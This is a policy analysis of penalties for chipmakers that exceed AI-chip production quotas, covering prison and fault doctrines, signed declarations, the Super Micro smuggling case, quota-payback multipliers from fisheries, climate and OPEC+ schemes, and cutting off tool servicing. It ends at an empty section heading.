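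### Why prison can deter where a fine can't

Suppose an executive would gain $5 million from the run in the base example and has a 20 percent chance of conviction. A fine would have to exceed $25 million to deter him, but many executives don't have that much, and the company could secretly reimburse him. If he would give up $7 million to avoid each year in prison, a 20 percent chance of a four-year sentence would be as bad for him as losing $5.6 million. That is enough to deter him, and the company can't serve the sentence for him.

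A company could pay the organisers of a covert run in advance for risking prison. Paying ten organisers $5.6 million each would cost $56 million, or 1.4 percent of the $4 billion gain. So the threat of prison would barely reduce the profit from a large run, but it would make the run much harder to staff. Some people would refuse at any price, and the executives who approved the payments would risk prison themselves.

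Prosecutors have to prove each person's guilt, which is usually harder than proving that the company broke the rules. If a company has a 20 percent chance of being convicted, and prosecutors convict an organiser in half of those cases, the organiser's chance of prison is 10 percent, and a four-year sentence amounts to an expected sentence of about five months.

### Evidence from cartels

The economists Gregory Werden and Marilyn Simon argued in *Why Price Fixers Should Go to Prison* (1987) that antitrust law needs a penalty that doesn't depend on wealth, because fines high enough to deter cartels would often exceed what companies can pay. In 2011, Werden and two US Justice Department lawyers, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett, reported that executives would offer prosecutors a higher fine in exchange for less time in prison, but never the reverse. Prosecutors had also uncovered cartels that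 operated in Europe and Asia but stayed out of the United States because their members feared prison.

These observations come from officials who favour prison, and the cartels may also have feared American lawsuits, in which customers can claim triple damages. A survey that Deloitte carried out for Britain's Office of Fair Trading in 2007 also suggests that criminal penalties deter. Companies ranked them as the strongest of five deterrents, ahead of fines, although no British court had yet jailed anyone for the country's new cartel offence. But managers may not act the way they say they would in a survey.

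Nobody has cleanly measured the effect of prison on the number of cartels. In 2004, Congress raised the maximum sentence for price-fixing from three years to ten, but the same law raised the maximum corporate fine tenfold and made leniency more attractive, so researchers can't easily separate the effects of the three changes. Actual sentences averaged about 20 months in the 2000s, up from about 8 in the 1990s. The longer sentences didn't stop every cartel, since prosecutors later uncovered a very large group of conspiracies among car-parts makers.

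Chip companies have experience with these laws. In 2006 and 2007, employees of Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) agreed to serve between 5 and 14 months in American prisons for fixing memory prices. In 2012, a US court sentenced two senior executives of the Taiwanese display maker AU Optronics to three years each. A foundry executive would have good reason to take a threat of prison seriously, at least from an American court.

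### Whom each standard of fault would reach

What prosecutors must prove about each person's state of mind determines how far up the company they can secure convictions. Under US export law, only people who break the rules wilfully can be imprisoned, which in practice means they knew their conduct was unlawful. This standard would cover those who plan an undeclared run or falsify its records, but not a chief executive who made sure that nobody told him.

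The doctrine of wilful blindness narrows that gap. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A chief executive who suspected that reported yields were false and cancelled an internal audit would probably meet this test. Carelessness isn't enough, so an executive who never thought about yields would not meet it.

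The responsible corporate officer doctrine goes much further, because it doesn't require proof that the officer knew of the violation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, an American supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses, and signs of them again months after warning him. Park said he had delegated the problem to reliable staff. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had not done so. Officers can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

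| Person in the fab | Knowledge | Wilful blindness | *Park* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | Only if someone told the board | If he suspected a run and blocked an inquiry | Seldom, as directors rarely control production |
| Chief executive | If he approved the run or learned of it | If he told staff not to report yields to him | Nearly always |
| Fab manager | Usually, as someone must schedule the wafers | If he ignored unexplained batches and avoided asking | Nearly always |
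| Yield engineer | If he altered the test results | If he suspected a false figure and avoided checking | Only if he had authority to correct it |
| Shift engineer | Seldom | Seldom, as he sees only part of the process | No, as he can't stop the run |

The *Park* doctrine, under which officers can be convicted of violations they had the power to prevent even if they didn't know about them, would give executives the strongest reason to check their subordinates' figures, but it would also expose them to punishment for other people's fraud. Courts have kept the penalties small: Park was fined $250, and two executives whose company's eggs spread salmonella were sentenced to three months in prison, which an appeals court upheld in 2016. A quota law could follow this pattern, with long sentences for people who knew or deliberately avoided knowing, and fines, bans from management or short prison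 terms for officers who failed to prevent a proven covert run. It should not apply *Park* to an unexplained yield gap, because honest fabs will have such gaps too.

### Signed output declarations

A quota authority could make knowledge of overproduction easier to prove by requiring named people to sign the fab's figures every month. The production planner would sign for wafer starts, the head of testing for good and bad dies, and the waste manager for scrap. The chief executive would sign the total and describe how he had checked it. A fab that hid 200,000 dies over a year would file twelve false declarations, each with several signatures, so prosecutors would no longer have to work out who was responsible for a number.

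In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency already carries up to five years in prison. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 sets a maximum of 20 years for executives who wilfully certify false company accounts. But a signature doesn't prove that the signer knew the figure was false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under that law. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Requiring a chief executive to state which checks he made would help, because if he hadn't made them, prosecutors could show that his statement was false.

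The authority should also give fabs a few weeks to correct a declaration without penalty. Otherwise an engineer who found an honest mistake would have a reason to hide it.

### The Super Micro case

The largest current prosecution of individuals over AI chips concerns exports. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the Californian server maker Super Micro, along with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while falsely claiming to be the end user. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had a shipping firm repack servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. At least $510 million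 worth allegedly went there within a few weeks in spring 2025.

The defendants allegedly hid this from Super Micro's own compliance staff by filling warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked real but didn't work. Prosecutors say that cameras filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department inspection. Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* that one of the company's auditors was allegedly being entertained at the buyer's expense while Sun sent him photographs of the dummies. Inspectors who switched on a random sample and checked the chips' secret keys would have exposed dummies like these.

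Super Micro itself faces no charges. It says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating with the investigation. If the allegations are true, a fine on the company would punish shareholders for a scheme that its co-founder hid from its compliance staff.

The three conspiracy charges carry maximum sentences of 20, 5 and 5 years, but judges often impose much less. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea could matter for Liaw's trial if he agrees to testify. The court has moved the trial from November to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

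On 8 December, prosecutors added a fourth person to the case, the Chinese executive Shuwei Shao. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes Shao and Chang as fugitives and says Liaw is awaiting trial. The new indictment also describes evidence of knowledge. Sun allegedly told Liaw that a Singaporean company, Megaspeed, couldn't pass Super Micro's compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Prosecutors with messages like that wouldn't need to rely on wilful blindness or *Park*, because they would have direct evidence of knowledge.

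### The Megaspeed investigation

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice on 16 November 2026. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected it with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Prosecutors now allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed, coordinated their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide the real buyers (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Megaspeed was not among the defendants and has said its business is lawful.

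The joint statement counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. That is a small number given that the alleged smuggling involves billions of dollars of chips, and the charges may not lead to convictions. The cases mostly seem to involve people who buy, sell or ship chips. In October, for example, agents arrested the owner of a Californian company over more than $300 million of servers (Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)). Criminal liability under a quota would have to cover the people who make the chips, most of whom work in Taiwan.

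### Taiwan's plan for an export crime

As of June 2026, exporting AI chips to China without a licence was not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to use other laws. In May they detained suspected chip smugglers for the first known time, accusing them of falsifying documents (Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026)). In August they charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, over 74 servers that reached China and 56 that didn't. They asked for the maximum sentence of five years for four of them, including the Nvidia manager, whom they accuse of authorising the release of the chips (ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026)).

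Taiwan's government wants a more direct offence. In October it said it would add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, under the Foreign Trade Act, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The fine is trivial compared with the price of a shipment, so nearly all the deterrence would come from the threat of prison.

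The change was not yet in force in early December. Taiwan's legislature held a public hearing on amending the act on 2 November. *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (許, 2026) reports that the controls on exports to China then covered 12 categories of wafer-making equipment but no integrated circuits, and had no matching criminal penalty. On 6 December the economy ministry said it was still studying wider controls and discussing them with companies (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*). Even once in force, the offence would cover only exports. A foundry could exceed a quota and sell the chips within Taiwan without committing the offence, so Taiwan would also need to criminalise undeclared production and false declarations.

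### Sentences for leaking chip technology

Courts in Taiwan and South Korea impose long prison sentences for some chip crimes. In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer at the toolmaker Tokyo Electron to ten years for stealing TSMC's data, the Taipei Times reports. In February 2025, a trial court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for passing memory technology to the Chinese company CXMT.

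These sentences punished theft from the country's largest chipmaker. An undeclared production run would enrich that chipmaker, and courts may be more lenient when the defendant is one of its leaders. In January 2021, a South Korean court sentenced Samsung's de facto head, Lee Jae-yong, to two and a half years for bribery. The government released him on parole that August and pardoned him a year later, citing the economy both times. An executive at a dominant foundry might expect similar treatment.

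### Scapegoats

Companies may also protect their leaders by blaming junior staff, whose names are on the records. The Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which engineers wrote software to cheat on pollution tests, resembles a false yield report. In 2017, US courts sentenced the engineer James Liang to 40 months and a mid-level manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. Prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but he stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States.

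Signed declarations could concentrate criminal liability on engineers if only they signed. Requiring signatures from every level up to the chief executive would spread that liability, and immunity for those who confess would give junior staff a way to avoid prosecution. The law should also let engineers refuse to sign a figure and record why, without losing their jobs.

### Extradition and dual criminality

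Neither Taiwan nor China has an extradition treaty with the United States. An American indictment can still stop executives from travelling to many countries, which would hurt those who have to meet foreign customers, but it would matter much less to an engineer who never leaves Taiwan.

Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, a condition known as dual criminality. The United States asked Britain to extradite Ian Norris, a former chief executive accused of fixing prices. In 2008, Britain's highest court refused the request on that charge because price-fixing alone had not been a crime in Britain at the time. Britain did extradite him in 2010 on charges of obstructing the investigation, and he was sentenced to 18 months in prison. The United States also sought the extradition of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, from Canada. Canada had no matching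 sanctions on Iran, but in 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that her case met the condition because she was accused of lying to a bank, which can be fraud in Canada.

A charge of signing a false declaration might succeed where a charge of exceeding the quota failed. The safest solution is for every party to adopt the same offences and promise to prosecute or extradite suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to criminalise what it prohibits, including when their own citizens do it abroad.

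Arresting a prominent executive also carries political risks. China detained two Canadians days after Canada arrested Meng, and held them for more than 1,000 days. It released them in September 2021, when Meng went home after a deal with American prosecutors.

### Employees acting on state orders

Threats of prison deter least when a government orders the covert production. An engineer might be imprisoned at home for refusing, but risks prison for obeying only if he travels abroad. Even under *Park*, a fab manager who had no power to stop production would have a defense. Punishing such people would deter few of them and would discourage them from talking to inspectors.

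Government officials who order a covert production run can often claim immunity in foreign courts, and their own government is unlikely to prosecute them. Foreign prosecutors could instead focus on executives who proposed the run or personally profited from it.

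## Deducting overproduction from future quotas

Fines work only if the violator has the money, and prison sentences work only if a court can reach the defendant. A quota authority can also cut next year's quota, which every legal chipmaker wants. Under a payback rule, each chip found above the quota removes m chips from the violator's later allocations. Payback requires no cash, so it can hurt a company like SMIC, whose equity would barely cover the $20 billion penalty in the base example. The loss from payback also rises with the price of chips, because the violator loses the scarcity rent on every chip it may no longer make.

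### How large the multiplier must be

An undeclared chip earns r at once. If the authority proves the offence, the violator loses m chips T years later, each of which would have earned the rent at that time, r′. With future money discounted at a yearly rate ρ, the deterrence condition becomes

p × m × r′ × exp(−ρT) > r.

If the rent stays constant, r and r′ cancel, leaving

m > 1 / (p × exp(−ρT)).

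With p at 0.2, a deduction two years after the offence and a discount rate of 15 percent, m must exceed about 6.7. For the base run of 100,000 chips, the company would then lose about 675,000 chips from future quotas.

This figure is highly sensitive to the rent. The table assumes that the chip sold for $50,000 at the time of the offence and that production still costs $10,000.

| Price when the deduction takes effect | Rent lost per chip | Minimum m |
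|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $15,000 | 18 |
| $50,000 | $40,000 | 6.7 |
| $100,000 | $90,000 | 3 |

If the rent grew by 15 percent a year, the growth would exactly offset the discounting, and m would only have to exceed 5. But the fab chooses when to cheat, so it will tend to overproduce in a shortage and expect the deduction to come when chips are cheaper. The authority can prevent this by multiplying m by the ratio of the rent at the time of overproduction to the rent at the time of the deduction, so that the violator owes a fixed value rather than a fixed number of chips.

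Secret side payments also raise the multiplier needed for deterrence. TSMC's ordinary margin on a B200 is about $1,350. If the designer paid TSMC another $10,000 for each undeclared accelerator, TSMC would gain $11,350 per undeclared chip and lose only $1,350 per chip deducted, so m would have to be about 57. The deduction should therefore also reduce the total number of chips the designer may order across all foundries.

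A fab can't lose more quota than it has, which limits how large a covert run the deduction can deter. Suppose a fab permanently forfeits its whole yearly quota Q, starting T = 2 years after the offence. The largest run this can deter is p × Q × exp(−ρT)/ρ, or about one year's legal output. If the fab expects the agreement to last only five years after the deduction begins, the limit falls to about half a year's output. That is still a high limit for a large fab, but a small packaging plant could have too little quota for deductions to deter it, just as it has too little money for fines to deter it.

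### EU fisheries

The European Union has the most detailed payback rules. Under Article 105 of its fisheries control regulation, a country that exceeds its quota for a fish stock loses later quota equal to the overrun times a factor, which rises with the size of the overrun relative to the quota. As adopted in 2009, the article set factors of 1.4 for overruns of 20 to 40 percent, 1.8 for 40 to 50 percent and 2 above that. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2158* (2025) shows two adjustments. Overruns of up to 100 tonnes carry a factor of 1 whatever their percentage, so Denmark, which caught 34 tonnes of one herring stock when it was allowed 2.8, lost only the excess amount from its later quota. An extra factor of 1.5 applies to overruns above 10 percent if the country has overfished the stock repeatedly or if the stock has a multi-year management plan.

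The factors rarely have much effect. In the updated list of about 30 deductions in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/890* (2026), only Irish herring has a basic factor above 1. Ireland caught 612 tonnes when it was permitted 336, so it owed twice the difference, or 553 tonnes. Its 2025 quota covered 462 tonnes of that, and the rest carried over to 2026.

Sometimes the debt far exceeds the quota. Spain owed 33 tonnes of sole in an area where it had been allowed 5 tonnes in 2024, so the Commission took most of the debt from Spain's Norway lobster quota. The rules allow such substitutions within the same area or between stocks of similar commercial value. Countries can also get more time to repay. Germany spread a debt of 21 tonnes over three years because a sudden cut would have stopped its boats from catching other species in the same nets. In 2013, Spain was given three years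 to repay a Norway lobster debt on the grounds that a large cut would lead to excessive discards, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 770/2013* (2013).

A chipmaker would make similar requests, and granting them would weaken the penalty. Spreading the deduction evenly over the second to sixth years after the offence would raise the minimum m from 6.7 to about 9.

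These deductions rely mainly on catches that countries declare. Concealed catches have taken much longer to repay. In the early 2000s, Scottish skippers and processors landed undeclared mackerel and herring worth about £63 million, sometimes using secret scales. Britain and Ireland repaid hidden catches through quota cuts from 2007 to 2012, one of the long paybacks listed in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1004/2010* (2010). The same regulation exempted fish caught in 2009 from the new multiplying factors because the rules did not yet apply that year. A chip agreement should therefore fix its multiplier before it issues the first quotas.

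### Kyoto and emissions trading

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, limited the emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Under its compliance rules, a country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne, and could not sell emission rights in the meantime. The extra 0.3 is little more than interest, at about 5 percent a year over five years. At a discount rate of 15 percent, m would have to be above 2.1 even if detection were certain.

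No country ever had its allowance cut under the 1.3 factor. The countries that remained bound by their targets met them, some by buying credits. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and left a year later, before the period ended. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for the second period, so they would have had no allowance to deduct from.

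Under the EU's emissions trading system, a company must surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. If it surrenders too few, it pays a fine of €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and must still surrender the missing allowances the following year. Companies responsible for around 99 percent of emissions usually surrender enough. But emissions are fairly easy to calculate from fuel records, and independent verifiers check the reports, so this high compliance is only weak evidence that similar penalties would deter cheating that is hard to detect.

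Ignoring the inflation adjustment, the fine and the missing allowance together are worth five allowances when an allowance costs €25, but only 2.3 when it costs €75. A chip agreement that used one-for-one payback plus a fine would also have a relatively weaker penalty as chip prices rose, unless the fine rose with them. In the base example, with both penalties imposed two years after the offence, the fine would have to be about $230,000 per chip.

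### OPEC+

OPEC+, an alliance of oil exporters that includes Russia, asks members that exceed their production quotas to produce that much less later, with no interest. In July 2024, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia agreed to make up by September 2025 for their overproduction in the first half of 2024, according to S&P Global's *Iraq, Russia and Kazakhstan submit OPEC+ compensation plans* (2024). The alliance later moved the deadline to June 2026 (Interfax, 2024) and then to December 2026 (TASS's *OPEC+ to compensate for overproduction until end of 2026*).

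The table covers the two producers with the most overproduction left to offset and shows how much remained under each successive plan. Each figure is the sum of a producer's monthly excesses in thousands of barrels a day, so 1,000 is about 30 million barrels.

| Plan | Kazakhstan | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 620 | 1,184 |
| April 2025 | 1,299 | 1,934 |
| September 2025 | 2,630 | 1,400 |
| February 2026 | 3,488 | 614 |
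| April 2026 | 3,166 | 417 |

By spring 2025, market participants and analysts were saying that members had generally not made the promised cuts (S&P Global (2025)). Kazakhstan's September 2025 plan put off most of its payback, with cuts of 10,000 to 35,000 barrels a day each month until the end of the year, rising to 650,000 in June 2026 (Interfax (2025)). It didn't make the larger cuts when they came due. In March 2026 it was supposed to produce 619,000 barrels a day below its quota, according to Trend, but it exceeded that reduced level by 780,000 (Interfax (2026)).

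Iraq's record looks better, partly because of the war in the Gulf. The plan published in April 2026 assigned all of Iraq's and the United Arab Emirates' remaining payback to the previous month. The war had cut both countries' output far below their quotas, so they appear to have repaid the last of their debts with oil they couldn't have produced anyway. A fab could do the same by taking its deduction in a year of weak demand or equipment failure. The authority should count a deducted chip as repaid only if the fab could otherwise have made and sold it.

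OPEC+ has little trouble detecting overproduction, because several outside organisations estimate each member's output every month. But it struggles to enforce payback, because a member that ignores it faces no further penalty and some governments have limited control over their producers. Foreign companies run Kazakhstan's huge Tengiz field, and Baghdad has little oversight of production in Iraqi Kurdistan.

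### The multipliers compared

With a constant rent, a deduction two years later and a 15 percent discount rate, the existing schemes would deter concealed overproduction only at these detection probabilities.

| Rule | Effective m | Minimum p |
|---|---|---|
| OPEC+ | 1 | Fails even at p = 1 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1.3 | Fails even at p = 1 |
| EU fisheries, overrun above 50 percent | 2 | 0.67 |
| EU emissions trading, allowance at €75 | 2.3 | 0.58 |
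| EU fisheries, overrun above 50 percent with the extra factor | 3 | 0.45 |
| EU emissions trading, allowance at €25 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Multiplier derived for the base example | 6.7 | 0.20 |

The comparison is a little unfair to these schemes, because they mostly deal with excesses that the authorities can see. But it does mean a chip agreement can't use their multipliers for undeclared runs.

### Honest and concealed overruns

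A fab whose yield is better than planned may exceed its quota unintentionally. If it reports the extra dies promptly, p is effectively 1, and deducting the same number from the next quarter's quota removes nearly all the gain. Deducting them two years later would leave the fab with a gain worth about a quarter of the rent, so late deductions should include interest.

In November 2025, Italy corrected its reported 2024 tuna catches after a technical problem with one vessel's reports, and the new figures put it about 2 percent over two fishing quotas. The Commission deducted the excess one for one, with no surcharge for the late correction. A quota authority could treat a fab's voluntary correction the same way and reserve the 6.7 multiplier for dies that inspectors find. The large gap between the two rates would give an honest fab a strong reason to report its errors. But a fab that had deliberately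 overproduced could also get the lower rate by confessing as soon as it expected an inspection, so that rate should end when inspectors first query the figures.

The lower rate also needs a ceiling, or companies would use it to borrow from future quotas whenever they wanted chips early. The 10 percent threshold for the EU's extra factor would be far too high. At the fab with 240,000 wafers a year, 10 percent is 430,000 accelerators, more than four times the base run. The surcharge for repeated overfishing is a better model, because honest errors in predicting yield should sometimes leave a fab under its quota, and a fab that exceeds its quota three years in a row is probably doing so deliberately.

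### Debtors who leave or renegotiate

Payback works only if the violator still wants to be in the agreement when the deduction is due, and each extra year of delay gives it more time to leave. If a fab expects a 10 percent chance each year that its country will withdraw, the minimum m rises from 6.7 to 8.2. A large debt may also make withdrawal more attractive. A company can't withdraw by itself, but it can lobby its government to do so.

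The United Arab Emirates left OPEC+ on 1 May 2026. By September it was pumping 470,000 barrels a day more than its last quota would have allowed, according to OPEC figures cited in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), though its national oil company disputes the data. Its debt from past overproduction was probably not why it left, since its scheduled payback had ended in March. But its exit shows that a deduction from future quotas would have mattered little to a member with large unused capacity.

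A debtor that stays in the agreement can bargain for a larger quota. Jim Burkhard, an oil analyst at S&P Global, pointed out in 2024 that higher quotas would make the compensation cuts easier to satisfy, so the compensation plans could strengthen the push for more output. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates gained an increase of 300,000 barrels a day in the baseline used to set its quota. If it could have used the full increase at once, two months of it would have covered its debt of 386,000.

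Negotiations over the 2027 oil quotas are another such opening. The alliance is having its members' capacity independently assessed to help set the quotas, and some members disagree about how much they can produce, as Birbayeva (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan and Six OPEC+ Countries Reaffirm Commitment to Oil Market Stability*. Kazakhstan's energy ministry denies that it is unhappy with its assessment. In its statement of 1 November, reproduced by Lee (2026) in *OPEC+ Countries Maintain Production Levels*, the alliance promised to conform fully to the production agreement but didn't mention compensation.

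A chip agreement could limit this bargaining by fixing each fab's basic quota several years in advance and making deductions automatic. Outstanding deductions should grow with interest. Even then, a fab might secretly make the chips deducted from its quota, so inspectors would have to watch it more closely until the deductions were complete.

### Shortages and dominant fabs

Deducting chips also hurts customers. If the fab with 240,000 wafers a year had to give up 675,000 of its 4.3 million accelerators, buyers who had done nothing wrong would receive 16 percent fewer.

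Chip buyers might also end up paying the penalty. Suppose this fab supplies the whole market, one company makes and sells the chips, and the price rises just enough to keep total spending at $215 billion. The price would climb from $50,000 to about $59,300. The company would earn the same revenue from fewer chips and save $6.75 billion in production costs, so the deduction would increase its profit. A small producer wouldn't be protected in this way, because its deduction would hardly affect the price.

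Giving the deducted quota to other fabs would keep the price down and make the violator bear the loss. But designers would have to adapt their chips to another foundry's process, which can take a year or more, and the other fabs might not have the capacity. If the world depends on one producer, the authority could let it make the deducted chips but pay it only their production cost. The authority would sell the chips at the market price and keep the difference. In the base example, the violator would still lose $40,000 on each of the 675,000 chips, and customers would receive their full supply.

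## Cutting off tool servicing, parts and materials

A fab that ignores a cut in its quota can keep making chips only while foreign companies keep its machines running. Those companies' governments can therefore punish it even if it has no money to take and its host state protects its managers. They can order toolmakers to withdraw their engineers and stop sending spare parts, or they can block deliveries of chemicals and blank wafers.

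### What a fab buys from abroad

The table lists the main inputs and who controls them. Leading fabs don't publish their stocks, so the last column gives rough estimates.

| Input | Main suppliers | Governments | Output starts to fall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk gases such as nitrogen | Linde, Air Liquide, Air Products | Britain, France, United States | Days |
| Field engineers and software support | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Netherlands, United States, Japan | Weeks |
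| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Japan | 1–3 months |
| Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | 1–3 months |
| Spare parts | The toolmakers and their own suppliers, such as the lens maker Zeiss | Netherlands, United States, Japan, Germany | 2–12 months |

A fab can keep printing existing designs without new masks or design software, so blocking those would mainly delay its next products. Bulk gases would run out first, but they are hard for outsiders to control because the gas plants often stand beside the fab and the host state could seize them.

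Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern, is harder to replace. It spoils within about a year, and engineers tune each process to a particular photoresist. In early 2019, a bad batch of photoresist ruined so many wafers at TSMC that the company expected to lose about $550 million of revenue that quarter.

Past interruptions did less harm than one would expect from the suppliers' market shares. In July 2019, Japan tightened its controls on exports of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a specialised plastic film to South Korea. Samsung and SK hynix kept producing by using their stocks and finding other suppliers. Japan approved some photoresist shipments within weeks, so this was never a full cut-off. In March 2022, war stopped two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's neon for chipmaking lasers, and fabs again avoided major stoppages.

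### How output would fall without parts

Chipmaking tools need constant maintenance, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate them and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Some experts cited in the article expect China's advanced tools to stop working within a year without this help.

The laser in a deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine, the generation before extreme ultraviolet (EUV), shows why parts matter. It can fire 6,000 pulses a second. If it fires a third of the time and its discharge chamber lasts 50 billion pulses, the fab must replace the chamber about every nine and a half months.

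A lithography machine has many parts that wear out. Suppose these parts fail at random, and that once every six months on average a machine needs a replacement that only the supplier can provide. Without spares, the share of machines still running after t months is exp(−t/6), which is 85 percent after one month, 61 percent after three, 37 percent after six and 14 percent after a year. A shared stock of one spare per machine would delay this decline by about six months. The fab could slow it further by stripping parts from machines that had stopped.

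The estimate assumes that nobody else can supply the part. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese fabs would stop running, because the toolmakers' engineers there are mostly Chinese and could stay on at higher pay. Parts would be the greater problem, but a Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply replacement lasers, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of other parts.

### Disabling machines remotely

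ASML may be able to stop its most advanced machines much faster. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable them if China invaded Taiwan (republished by the South China Morning Post as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). When Dutch officials asked about the threat, ASML reassured them that it could do this remotely, according to two people cited in the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. ASML has never publicly used this ability, so its reliability is unknown.

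A remote shutdown limited to EUV machines would not affect SMIC, because ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. A fab in Taiwan or South Korea might disconnect its machines from ASML's network before cheating. To counter this, the agreement could require each machine to stop unless ASML sent it a new authorisation code every month. However, a software fault or a cyberattack on ASML could then halt much of the world's advanced chip production.

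### Fujian Jinhua and the 2022 withdrawal

The most successful cut-off so far was against Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company that was preparing to make memory chips in a new plant costing more than $5 billion. In October 2018, the US Commerce Department restricted its access to American technology, after the American chipmaker Micron accused it of stealing trade secrets. American toolmakers withdrew their staff within days, and Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, suspended joint development. Jinhua never reached the large-scale production it had planned.

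In February 2024, a US judge acquitted Jinhua of the criminal charges. By then the company had lost more than five years. Sanctions that don't require a court ruling are fast, but they can ruin a company that is never proven guilty.

The next large withdrawal of tool servicing achieved less. On 7 October 2022, BIS barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA pulled staff out of the memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. In 2023, YMTC was selling chips with 232 layers of memory cells, among the most advanced in the world, although the research firm TrendForce had predicted in December 2022 that it might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024.

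SMIC also kept producing chips and expanding. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. During 2023, SMIC's total capacity, most of it for older chips, grew from about 714,000 to 806,000 wafers a month, measured in 200 mm equivalents. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* concludes that the controls slowed China's progress without stopping it, leaving it about five years behind in advanced logic. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* is more positive, judging that limits on equipment have significantly set back China's AI chipmaking.

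Jinhua was probably easier to stop than YMTC and SMIC because it was still installing its tools and learning its process. YMTC and SMIC had working production lines and experienced engineers, and Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could still help them. A fab with a chip quota would resemble YMTC and SMIC more than Jinhua.

### Dutch limits on servicing

The Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in 2023, but it let the company keep servicing machines already in China. In April 2024, the US government was pressing the Netherlands to stop that servicing, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Later that year, press reports said the Dutch government planned to let some service licences lapse. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*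 warned that advanced DUV machines might stop working in 2025.

The full ban never came, and ASML can still provide basic maintenance, but not upgrades that improve performance beyond narrow limits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, the fabs get around this restriction by buying wafer stages, lenses and sensors on secondary markets, some of them from machines dismantled abroad, and hiring independent engineers to install them.

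The partial limits have left China with many working lithography machines. *The Lithography Loophole*, by the Washington think tank AEI, counts several hundred DUV machines and judges that they can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. AEI therefore wants the allies to restrict servicing.

### The MATCH Act

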